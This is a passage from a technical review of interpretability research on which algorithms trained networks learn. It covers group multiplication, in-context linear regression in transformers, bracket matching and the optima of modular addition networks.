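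Morwani and colleagues trained 2,000 squaring neurons for 75,000 steps with an L2,3 penalty of 0.00001, in batches of 1,000 products. They doubled the learning rate eight times, from 0.05 to 12.8. At the start, each neuron's weights were spread over the representations. By the end, each neuron's weights were concentrated in a single representation, and higher-dimensional representations had more neurons. The margin approached the predicted maximum. Smaller runs on S3 and S4 gave the same result.

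As in the run on addition modulo 71, the margin is the strongest evidence, because it could not approach the maximum if the network left out a large representation. At the maximum, each representation's share of the total cubed length is proportional to $d_n^{2.5}$, which is 33% for the six-dimensional representation and only 0.4% for the sign representation.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues studied a more ordinary network, with a trained embedding for each input, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an output layer. They proposed that the network stores $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in its embeddings, multiplies the two matrices in the hidden layer, and scores each answer $c$ by $\chi(abc^{-1})$.

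Their main example is a network trained on S5. Of its 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign representation, and 2 were always off. The scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the standard character, 0.51 with the sign character, and 0 with the others. Together, the standard and sign characters explained 85% of the variation in the scores. The embeddings spanned only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which is $4^2 + 1^2$.

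Interventions gave evidence that the product $\rho(ab)$ was important, although it accounted for only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons, compared with 77% for the separate inputs $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$. Deleting the part that depended on the product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than giving every answer equal probability. Deleting the parts that depended on only one input had no effect. Replacing the hidden layer's product terms with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

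The same analysis worked for seven groups: two cyclic groups, two groups of polygon symmetries, S5, S6 and the even rearrangements of five objects. For each group, the team trained four networks of this kind and four transformers. But the analysis doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The experiments test whether the matrix product is present and needed, regardless of how the network computes it.

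### Comparing positions

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, each with 40% of the products as training data. When they plotted a neuron's response to one of its inputs, they found only a few distinct values, and the response was constant on each coset of some subgroup.

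A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the rearrangements that leave the object in place 5 where it is. Multiplying every element of the subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move the object from place 5 to place 2.

In one example from the paper, a neuron tests whether the product $ab$ moves an object from place 5 to place 1. Its first input is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place $a$ moves to place 1. Its second input is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where $b$ moves the object from place 5. The inputs cancel exactly when $b$ moves the object to the place that $a$ moves to place 1. Otherwise their sum is positive or negative, and because ReLU removes negative sums, a second neuron with reversed signs must detect those cases. A group of such neurons for each of the 25 pairs of places can identify any rearrangement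 of five objects.

More than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of them the variation within cosets was below a millionth of the total. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

The two accounts can explain much of the same evidence because they lead to the same scores. Suppose a network counts the places where $ab$ and $c$ put the same object. For five objects, this count equals $1 + \chi(abc^{-1})$, where $\chi$ is the standard character. A correlation with the character therefore can't show that the network multiplied matrices. Recovering $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer can't show this either, because every entry of the standard matrix is a weighted sum of 0/1 indicators for whether $ab$ moves place $j$ to place $i$.

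Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons for related subgroups had a correlation near 0, even though they often shared a representation. But cosets alone don't explain why each neuron uses only one representation, because S5 has 156 subgroups and a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations. The team suggested that margin maximisation might be responsible, and Theorem 9 shows that it does restrict each neuron to one representation when the neurons use a squaring activation.

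### Vectors that a representation permutes

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each earlier team had described part of the same structure. The matrices in the standard representation of S3 move the triangle's three corners onto one another. Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that a representation permutes in this way a $\rho$-set. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard representation of S5 has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions.

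For a representation $\rho$ and a $\rho$-set $B$, they propose that the network computes

$$f(a,b)[c] = -\sum_{s,t\in B} s^\top\rho(c)\,t\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s^\top\rho(a)\,r - r^\top\rho(b)\,t\big),$$

with one vector $r$ for the whole sum. Each pair $(s,t)$ needs at least one neuron, so the standard representation of S5 takes at least 25. The value $s^\top\rho(a)\,r$ is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also constant on cosets, because some rearrangements leave $s$ unchanged. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties exactly when it has this form.

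Since $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ only permute the vectors in $B$, we can relabel the terms of the sum and get

$$f(a,b)[c] = -\sum_{s,t\in B} s^\top\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,t\;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r^\top(s-t)\big).$$

The score now depends only on $g = a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity when $c$ is right. For the standard representation of S5, the formula simplifies further. Let $r_1, \dots, r_5$ be the products of $r$ with the five vectors. Apart from a constant, the score is

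$$-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r_{g(j)} - r_j\big),$$

where $g(j)$ is the place to which $g$ moves place $j$. The right answer loses nothing. A wrong answer loses points for every place that $g$ moves to one with a higher value. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from the coset example, it loses 2 points if $g$ swaps places 1 and 2, and 8 points if $g$ swaps places 1 and 5.

The individual neurons have the form of a best squaring neuron, with $t$ replaced by $-t$. Wu and colleagues found the shared vectors by examining trained ReLU networks, so in this respect the margin calculation predicts more about the weights than Theorem 9 states. But it doesn't predict cosets, because every choice of vectors $s$ and $t$ is equally good for a squaring neuron.

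The neurons also combine differently. A max-margin squaring network needs many different vectors $r$ to give all the wrong answers the same score, whereas these ReLU networks use one vector per representation and give different wrong answers different scores. The theorem's construction multiplies matrix entries, using two neurons for each product, but a ReLU network can have neurons of the same form and compute its scores another way. Finding the predicted weights is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm without also working out what the activation does with them.

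### What interventions and formal guarantees can test

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account with a series of interventions, most of which changed accuracy as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

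| Intervention | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects have the same direction in both groups. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both, a result Stander and colleagues had counted as evidence for the coset account. The interventions could have refuted that account, but these results do little to confirm it.

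Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates that network's margin. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this bound for some pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly. For the $\rho$-set account, the idealised margin is the same for every pair, so the program needs to calculate it for only one.

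They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. Checking all 14,400 products directly took 2.20 seconds on average and gave an accuracy of 100%. The $\rho$-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. The coset program guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box, so it isn't detailed enough to give a useful guarantee.

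A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the explanation, because Wu and colleagues' coset program may, as they acknowledge, make needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves open. But a high guarantee is strong evidence for the explanation, because the program would fail if the real weights were far from it.

The $\rho$-set account was visibly wrong for 45 of the networks, because either $r$ differed between neurons or some pairs $(s,t)$ were missing. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Networks in which $r$ varied tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had left them at a poor local minimum. If so, a prediction based on the global optimum would fail for these networks even if it used the right architecture and norm.

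### Which representations networks learn

The squaring networks used every representation, as Theorem 9 predicts, but the ReLU networks usually didn't. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 with different random seeds. Most often a network learned two of the six non-trivial representations, typically the sign and the standard. None learned the six-dimensional one, which has the largest share of the weights in a max-margin squaring network. Transformers had more parameters than the networks with one hidden layer but learned even fewer representations.

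The choice of representations doesn't follow the margin either. A squaring network limited to one representation of S5 would reach 55% of the maximum L2,3 margin with the standard, and between 75% and 83% with any of the other four that can solve the task alone. The sign-standard gives the highest margin of these four. Chughtai and colleagues also note that it performs better than the standard for the same weight norm, yet their networks learned the standard far more often. The sign and the standard together reach 78%, which narrows the gap.

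Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the number of neurons each representation needs. The standard representation needs only 25, but the sign-standard needs 100, most of a hidden layer of 128, because its smallest $\rho$-set has 10 vectors. They report that ranking the representations by the size of their smallest $\rho$-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. But Chughtai and colleagues describe the sign-standard and the two five-dimensional representations as about equally common, which weakens this support.

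Width could therefore matter more here than in modular addition, where the transformers had enough neurons for every frequency. The trained embeddings could also be responsible, as in modular addition. A $d$-dimensional representation occupies $d^2$ directions in the embedding, so a penalty on extra directions would fall most heavily on the six-dimensional one. The ReLU and squaring networks also differ in activation, norm and the share of products they trained on, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

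## What deeper transformers learn on in-context regression

On in-context regression, a single layer of linear attention learns to take one gradient step, and a stack of such layers can take several. The optimality proofs don't cover standard transformers, which also have softmax attention, normalisation layers and MLPs (small fully connected networks that process each token separately). Researchers have instead trained these models and compared them with known regression methods.

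### Accuracy on familiar prompts

Garg and colleagues measured their 12-layer transformer's squared error as a share of the answer's variance. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, just enough to determine the coefficients, least squares makes no error, while the transformer's error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006.

The transformer can't have reached these errors by memorizing coefficient vectors. It saw 32 million of them during training, and using the best one for each prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 vectors reached a similar error to the original, although the best of those would leave an error of about 0.5.

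One gradient step per layer can't explain them either. In the limit of many dimensions, with as many examples as dimensions, the best $k$ gradient steps with fixed learning rates leave $1/(k+1)$ of the variance unexplained. Twelve steps therefore leave about 8%, roughly four times the transformer's error at 20 examples. The result at 40 examples is less informative because the problem is much easier, and twelve well-chosen steps would leave only about 0.01% in the same limit.

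*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) compared trained transformers with gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares. The method that best matched a transformer depended on its depth and the noise in the data. Wide and deep models approached the Bayesian estimator, the best possible predictor given how the prompts are generated.

They also used probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The late layers encoded the coefficient vector and moment matrices, which are sums of products of the examples' entries. But the encoding was nonlinear, so the probes may have done part of the computation themselves. And finding a quantity in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

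### Gradient descent with curvature correction

Von Oswald and colleagues found a more specific match in models built only from linear attention. With several layers, these models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they call GD++ described them well. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also transforms every input, including the query:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top .$$

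The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of $S$ measure this variation. A learning rate small enough to be stable in the direction with the largest eigenvalue makes little progress in the direction with the smallest. GD++ changes an eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81. With the best learning rate for each case, a gradient step removes 40% of the error in the coefficients along these directions before the change and 72% after it.

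The transformation doesn't change the answer, because it applies the same matrix to the examples and the query. Any linear rule that fits the old inputs has a counterpart that fits the new ones and gives the same prediction.

Von Oswald and colleagues first tested GD++ on a looped model, which applies one layer twice with the same weights. The model's predictions aligned with those of GD++, both on prompts like those in training and on different ones. Its weights also matched the GD++ construction. After the same scale correction as in the one-layer experiment, averaging the two sets of weights gave a model that worked as well as either original.

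Matching a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer required fitting a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss, so the result shows a match in behaviour only. The loss could have risen because the layers compute something else, or because the correction missed some of the symmetries in a deeper network.

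They also tested models closer to standard transformers. Softmax and layer normalisation weakened the match, as the one-layer experiments had shown. When they put each $x_i$ and $y_i$ in separate tokens, as Garg and colleagues did, a two-layer model matched one gradient step instead of two. Shortly before the model's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token. This suggests that the first layer learned to join each $x_i$ with its $y_i$, leaving only the second layer for regression.

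MLPs extend the idea to nonlinear problems. If an MLP turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, a linear attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear model that uses those features as inputs. On sine-wave regression, a trained model of this kind made predictions similar to those of an MLP after one gradient step on its last layer.

### Iterative Newton

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a different algorithm for standard transformers. Least squares requires the inverse of $S$. Iterative Newton approximates this inverse by a matrix $M_k$ that it improves repeatedly:

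$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k\, g, \qquad g = \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

With one-dimensional inputs, $S$ and $M_k$ are numbers $s$ and $m_k$. Each iteration squares the relative error $1 - s\,m_k$, since $1 - s(2m_k - s\,m_k^2) = (1 - s\,m_k)^2$. An error of 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256.

If this method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, then $k$ iterations give exactly the same coefficients as $2^k$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, so ten iterations match 1,024 steps. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$ instead. This changes the intermediate coefficients, but the equivalent number of steps still doubles with each iteration.

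They trained the same architecture as Garg and colleagues on the same data. A transformer normally makes a prediction only after its last layer, so to study the earlier layers they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on each layer's activations. They then compared each readout's errors with those of each algorithm after different numbers of steps, and recorded the number of steps that matched best.

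Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps that best matched a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. The last few layers agreed with least squares.

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on harder data, in which the inputs had 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half, and these directions changed with every prompt. The final transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as on the easier data, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This counts against preconditioned gradient descent with a fixed matrix, because no single matrix can correct for directions that keep changing.

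### Why a matching rate is weak evidence

The comparison depends on the retrained readouts. A readout finds the best linear prediction from a layer's activations, but the network never makes that prediction. A layer may contain partial results that only the new readout combines into an estimate. Some improvement with depth would be unsurprising in any network that builds its answer gradually, but it isn't guaranteed. Fu and colleagues found that an LSTM's predictions did not improve across layers.

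The similarity score can also be high for two methods that differ greatly in precision in the second half of the prompt. It compares errors at every position, and the first half contains too few examples to determine the coefficients. Even least squares makes large errors there, and any good method makes nearly the same ones, which can raise the score.

Several algorithms also improve at the same rate. The transformer's layers were linearly related to the steps of BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, as well as to Newton iterations. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, one that uses curvature as well as the gradient. They also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later obtained second-order rates from a variant of gradient descent.

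GD++ can reach such a rate if $\gamma$ is tuned for each layer. For example, if the eigenvalues of $S$ lie within 20% of 1, between 0.8 and 1.2, one transformation with $\gamma = 1/3$ moves them all to between 0.430 and 0.444, a spread of less than 2% either way. Once the eigenvalues are this close together, each further layer roughly squares their relative spread, much as Newton's method squares its error. A fast rate therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two algorithms.

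Matching weights would distinguish GD++ from Newton's method, because the two algorithms store different things. GD++ keeps transformed inputs and the remaining errors in the tokens, whereas a Newton network has to build up the inverse. Weights also determine what a network does on every prompt, including untested ones.

Fu and colleagues prove by construction that a transformer can run Newton's method, but their trained model can't be using that construction. It needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ iterations, so a 12-layer network could perform only four iterations, while the trained network matched about 21. The construction also uses ReLU attention instead of softmax and lets every token see the whole prompt.

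### What the architecture can express and what training finds

If a transformer ran an iterative algorithm, more layers should keep making it more precise. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested this by training transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions.

At first, precision improved faster with depth than it does with gradient descent steps, in line with Fu and colleagues' findings. Then it levelled off, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers and a best mean squared error of around $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent can reach about $10^{-14}$, where 32-bit rounding errors prevent further improvement.

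One cause is the architecture. Gradient descent and Newton's method both require multiplication, and Liu and colleagues proved that a single softmax attention layer can't square its inputs exactly. In practice, two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with an error of $10^{-8}$, but an eight-layer transformer trained to multiply numbers only got its error down to $10^{-6}$.

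Training is another cause. Liu and colleagues tested BaseConv, an architecture that combines convolutions with direct multiplication of activations and can therefore express gradient descent exactly. With weights set by hand, it reached an error of about $10^{-13}$. But when they trained it on the regression task in the usual way, it did no better than the transformers.

They traced part of the problem to random differences between batches of training prompts, which eventually drown out the small remaining gradient. Adjusting the learning rate to this noise and averaging the updates let three-layer models reach an error of $10^{-13}$, but these models had an easier task because they were trained to output the gradient itself. They also trained models to output the result of up to four gradient steps, with an error of $10^{-10}$. They did not get a model to learn precise gradient descent from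 the regression answers alone.

The plateau at $10^{-8}$ rules out an exact implementation of an iterative algorithm. It is weaker evidence against an approximate one, because an error that small contributes almost nothing to the training loss. Fu and colleagues suggest that this also explains the slower progress in their last layers.

### Larger answers

Liu and colleagues gave a 12-layer transformer a harder test by making the hidden coefficients ten times as large, which put the prompts outside the training range. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about $10^8$. Gradient descent, GD++, Newton's method and least squares are all linear in the answers $y_i$, so making every answer ten times as large multiplies their squared error by 100.

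Naim, Bolte and Asher examined this failure in detail in the 2026 revision of *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained 12-layer transformers to fit polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then tested them with coefficients drawn between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The table gives their results for straight lines, alongside those of kernel ridge regression, a classical method that is linear in the $y_i$. The middle column divides the transformer's error by the mean squared answer, $4\sigma^2/9$.

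| $\sigma$ | Transformer, squared error | As a share of the mean squared answer | Kernel ridge regression, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% | 0.000022 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.000094 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.00021 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 39% | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 61% | 0.0023 |

As expected, kernel ridge regression's error is about 100 times as large at $\sigma = 10$ as at $\sigma = 1$. Just doubling $\sigma$ increases the transformer's error more than 4,000-fold. The researchers found similar curves for polynomials up to degree 6.

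The normalisation before the output partly explains the failure. It limits the size of the vector from which the transformer makes its prediction, so the prediction has a fixed maximum. But a model trained without the final normalisation failed in the same way, with an error of 0.025 at $\sigma = 2$ and 36 at $\sigma = 10$, which suggests that the network also doesn't compute the right answer internally.

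Naim and colleagues found a second possible cause. As queries moved further outside the training range, the first layer's attention concentrated on fewer tokens, until it effectively used about two. Spreading the attention more evenly didn't solve the problem, and neither did training models with linear attention or several other alternatives to softmax. The concentration may contribute to the failure, but these experiments don't establish it as the main cause.

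These results show that the trained transformers don't implement any of the candidate algorithms over the full range of inputs. They could still approximate one within the training range, because softmax attention and MLPs can approximate multiplication well for numbers of the sizes that occur in training and badly for larger ones. The network's steps might then resemble those of GD++ or Newton's method on prompts like those in training, but testing this would require intervening on the intermediate steps.

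### Inputs in new directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead of the size of the answers. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, drawing all the inputs from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested it on inputs from the other ten dimensions and from the whole space.

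Least squares works in any subspace, but the transformer was accurate only on inputs like those it had trained on. Restricting the hidden coefficients instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Even on familiar prompts, the transformer's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

Prompts from the training distribution also tended to produce activations that varied mainly along the same two directions, whereas other prompts did not. A measure of this pattern correlated strongly with low loss, so it could help predict when the model will fail.

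Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these models generalise. Their case against least squares as a general procedure is convincing. The subspace test is less decisive against gradient descent, because a linear attention layer that had learned an exact gradient step would fail it too. If training inputs never leave a subspace, the weights that act on the other directions don't affect the loss, so they receive no gradient and stay near their starting values.

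When the restriction applies to the hidden coefficients, even the best possible network should fail. The other ten input dimensions never influence $y$ during training, so the optimal prediction ignores them. We could predict this failure by deriving the optimum for this training distribution, but not by assuming that the network learns least squares.

These findings seem to conflict with earlier results from Garg and colleagues, who describe their transformer as quite robust to changes in the prompts. Hill and colleagues suggest that the transformer succeeded because the shift occurred within the prompt, between the examples and the query. Garg and colleagues also tested shifts between training and test prompts, such as added noise. But their training inputs covered all 20 dimensions, and they kept the inputs at their usual average size in every test except those on scaling. When they enlarged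 only the query, doubling its size did little harm, and accuracy declined slowly beyond that.

More varied training also helped the larger transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the architecture may still be able to learn a more general method even if it fails after narrow training.

### Constructions and trained networks

Researchers have designed weights for many other regression algorithms. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression and least squares as closely as desired. For least squares, the number of layers needed for near-optimal accuracy grows only logarithmically. Liu and colleagues credit Giannou and colleagues (2024) with showing that linear attention can implement Newton's method exactly. As with von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer weights, only an optimality proof or a trained example can give evidence that training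 finds such weights.

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, did look for his construction in trained networks. The task is to fit a straight line to 50 points. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, $V$ the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the answers, the least-squares prediction for a query $u$ is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x).$$

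Linear attention can compute $C$ and $V$ but can't divide $C$ by $V$. Building on an idea from Akyürek and colleagues, Hagiwara uses layer normalisation for the division. His network has two layers and four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second, attention produces the vector $(V, \epsilon, -\epsilon, -V)$, where $\epsilon$ is proportional to $C(u - \bar x)$ and much smaller than $V$. Layer normalisation then divides each entry by the standard deviation of all four, which is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$. The second entry becomes $\sqrt2\,\epsilon/V$, which is proportional to the required term $C(u - \bar x)/V$.

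He trained ten networks of this shape to output the least-squares prediction, with a penalty that pushed unneeded input and output weights towards zero. If a network divides in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should correlate with $1/V$. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. In one of these, a single entry of the query token held nearly the whole answer, and setting all the other output weights to zero barely changed the fitted line.

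*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents a similar construction for masked attention, in which a token can use only the tokens before it, and reports a trained model that uses this construction.

In Hagiwara's other eight runs, the correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.73. The most accurate of the ten networks had a correlation of 0.51, so it probably relied on another method, which he has not yet identified. All ten had the same architecture and task, and differed only in their starting weights and randomly drawn training prompts.

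## Many optimal networks, and how training chooses among them

We can infer a trained network's algorithm from an optimum only if all the optima share that algorithm. The theorems on modular addition and linear attention prove that they do in those settings. On other tasks, the best networks can differ so much internally that we learn little about how a network works from knowing it is optimal. We then also need to know which optimum training reaches, and several groups have tried to find out by following the weights through training.

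### Bracket matching

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) characterised the optimal transformers for predicting the next bracket in a string of nested brackets that begins, for example, "[()(". A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, here the second "(". A programmer would track the open brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing it when its partner arrives. Earlier researchers had reported stack-like attention patterns, with most of the weight on the last unmatched bracket.

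Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. They proved that such a network can be optimal for strings of every length only if its second layer satisfies a balance condition. A matched pair does not affect what comes next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. For them to cancel whichever closing bracket is the query, the ratio of the attention on the two brackets must be the same for every such query.

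To see why, suppose a matched pair leaves a small remainder. We can insert the same pair into a string thousands of times without changing the correct prediction, but the remainders add up until they dominate the attention output. Layer normalisation then shrinks everything else, including information about which bracket is still open. The proof assumes that every bracket contributes something after normalisation. Conversely, a network that satisfies the condition can predict perfectly if its first-layer outputs are suitable and its MLP is large enough.

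Almost any attention pattern can satisfy the condition, even uniform attention, which gives every bracket the same weight. Suppose each opening bracket contributes a vector that encodes its type and depth, and its partner contributes the negative of that vector. Matched pairs then cancel, so for "[()(" the sum contains only "[" at depth 1 and "(" at depth 2. The last bracket is at depth 2, so the MLP looks up the entry for depth 2 and finds "(". The sum holds the same information as a stack, but the attention pattern doesn't show this.

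Training also produced many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested at most 4 deep. All the transformers predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. For each architecture, the team measured the average squared distance between the attention patterns from 40 random initialisations.

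| Network | Average squared distance between patterns |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The standard transformers' patterns differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do. With the first layer fixed, the patterns were much more alike, although the theorem still allows many of them. So training narrows the choice in that case, but the optimum doesn't explain why.

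Networks that violated the balance condition more were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. The team then added a loss term that penalises a network for changing its predictions when matched brackets appear at the start of a string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The theory was therefore informative about the balance condition, which all the optima share, but not about the attention pattern, which varies among them.

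Unlike the modular addition result, the bracket theorem doesn't rank the optima by the size of their weights. Wen and colleagues proved that an approximate balance condition still holds under a sufficiently small weight penalty, but they didn't work out which attention pattern has the smallest norm. Minimizing the norm might single out one kind of solution here too.

### Families of optima for modular addition

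Without a norm, modular addition also has many optima. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) studied the squaring network with a squared-error loss, computed after subtracting the mean from the scores. He showed that this loss depends on the weights only through certain sums over neurons, in which each term is a product of three Fourier coefficients, two from the input lists and one from the output list. The loss is zero if the sums that represent waves in $a+b-c$ equal 1 and the sums for unwanted waves equal 0.

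Tian combines partial solutions in two ways. The first places two networks side by side, which adds their sums. The second pairs every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other and multiplies their coefficients, which multiplies the sums. An unwanted sum that is zero in either network is then zero in the product, so two networks that each remove some of the unwanted waves can together remove all of them.

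For example, consider three neurons of one frequency whose two input phases are both 0°, both 120° and both 240°, and whose output phase is the sum of the input phases. These neurons cancel every unwanted wave except those in $2a-c$ and $2b-c$. Two other neurons, with phases (0°, 0°, 0°) and (0°, 180°, 180°), cancel those two waves. The product of the two sets combines each neuron in the first with each in the second, multiplying their coefficients and so adding their phases. The resulting six neurons produce no unwanted waves. Apart from sign changes that disappear on squaring, they are the same six that reach the maximum margin.

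Not every optimal network consists purely of single-frequency neurons. A group of four neurons is nearly enough for a frequency, but it leaves a wave in $c$ that doesn't depend on the inputs. One group of six neurons can cancel this wave for all the groups of four if its output weights include their frequencies, which gives the network zero loss. A memorising network with one neuron for each of the $p^2$ sums also has zero loss. Tian's rules for combining solutions apply to a finite set of neurons, and *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) extends them to a continuous distribution of neurons.

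Weight decay helps select among these optima. By Tian's formulas, the squared Euclidean norm of the memorising network is $(p^2/6)^{1/3}$ times that of the network with six neurons per frequency, or about 4.5 times for $p = 23$. Tian argues that training with weight decay favours solutions with fewer neurons, although he hasn't proved that a zero-loss path leads from the memorising solution to a smaller one.

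He trained 512 squaring neurons with Adam and a small weight decay on 90% of the sums for moduli of 23, 71 and 127. Around 95% of the learned groups matched his constructions with four or six neurons. Groups of four became more common as the modulus grew. Increasing the weight decay also shifted the networks towards smaller groups, until all the weights collapsed to zero.

Some valid optima never appeared. One uses nine neurons for a frequency and has a squared norm 14% larger than the six-neuron group's, so weight decay could explain its absence. But the six-neuron solutions also have an adjustable phase, and training strongly favored values that made the group symmetric. Loss and norm can't explain this pattern, because the phase affects neither.

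### Frequencies that compete within a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how a neuron gets its frequency. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues follow each one separately, using squaring neurons with shared input weights and all $p^2$ sums as data. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the amplitudes of one frequency in the input and output weights, and $D = 2\phi-\psi$ its misalignment, where $\phi$ is the input phase and $\psi$ the output phase. While the weights are small,

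$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt}\approx -p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D .$$

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two phases give a plus.) A frequency with a misalignment below 90° grows, and one above 90° shrinks until its phases have turned enough to bring the misalignment below 90°. No other frequency or neuron appears in the equations, so each frequency grows independently.

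The equations keep $\alpha^2\beta\sin D$ constant, so the phases must align as the amplitudes grow. Suppose a frequency starts with $\alpha=\beta$ and a misalignment of 90°. By the time $\beta$ has doubled, $\alpha^2\beta$ is 14 times as large, so $\sin D$ has fallen to 1/14 and the misalignment to about 4°. The phases are therefore nearly aligned while the weights are still small.

After that, growth is faster than exponential. The equations reduce to $d\beta/dt \approx 2p\beta^2$, whose solution reaches infinity in finite time, at a moment that depends on the starting size. Suppose two aligned frequencies start at sizes 1 and 0.8, in units of the small starting scale. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 2.9, and when the first reaches 100, the second is at 3.8. A modestly larger starting size is therefore enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron. If all the frequencies start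 at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates.

He et al. checked this by varying the starting amplitude and misalignment and measuring the amplitude after 10,000 steps. Frequencies that started larger and better aligned ended up larger, as predicted. When they trained on only 75% of the sums, with weight decay, the losing frequencies also kept growing while the network memorised the data. Weight decay later removed them, and accuracy on the held-out sums rose.

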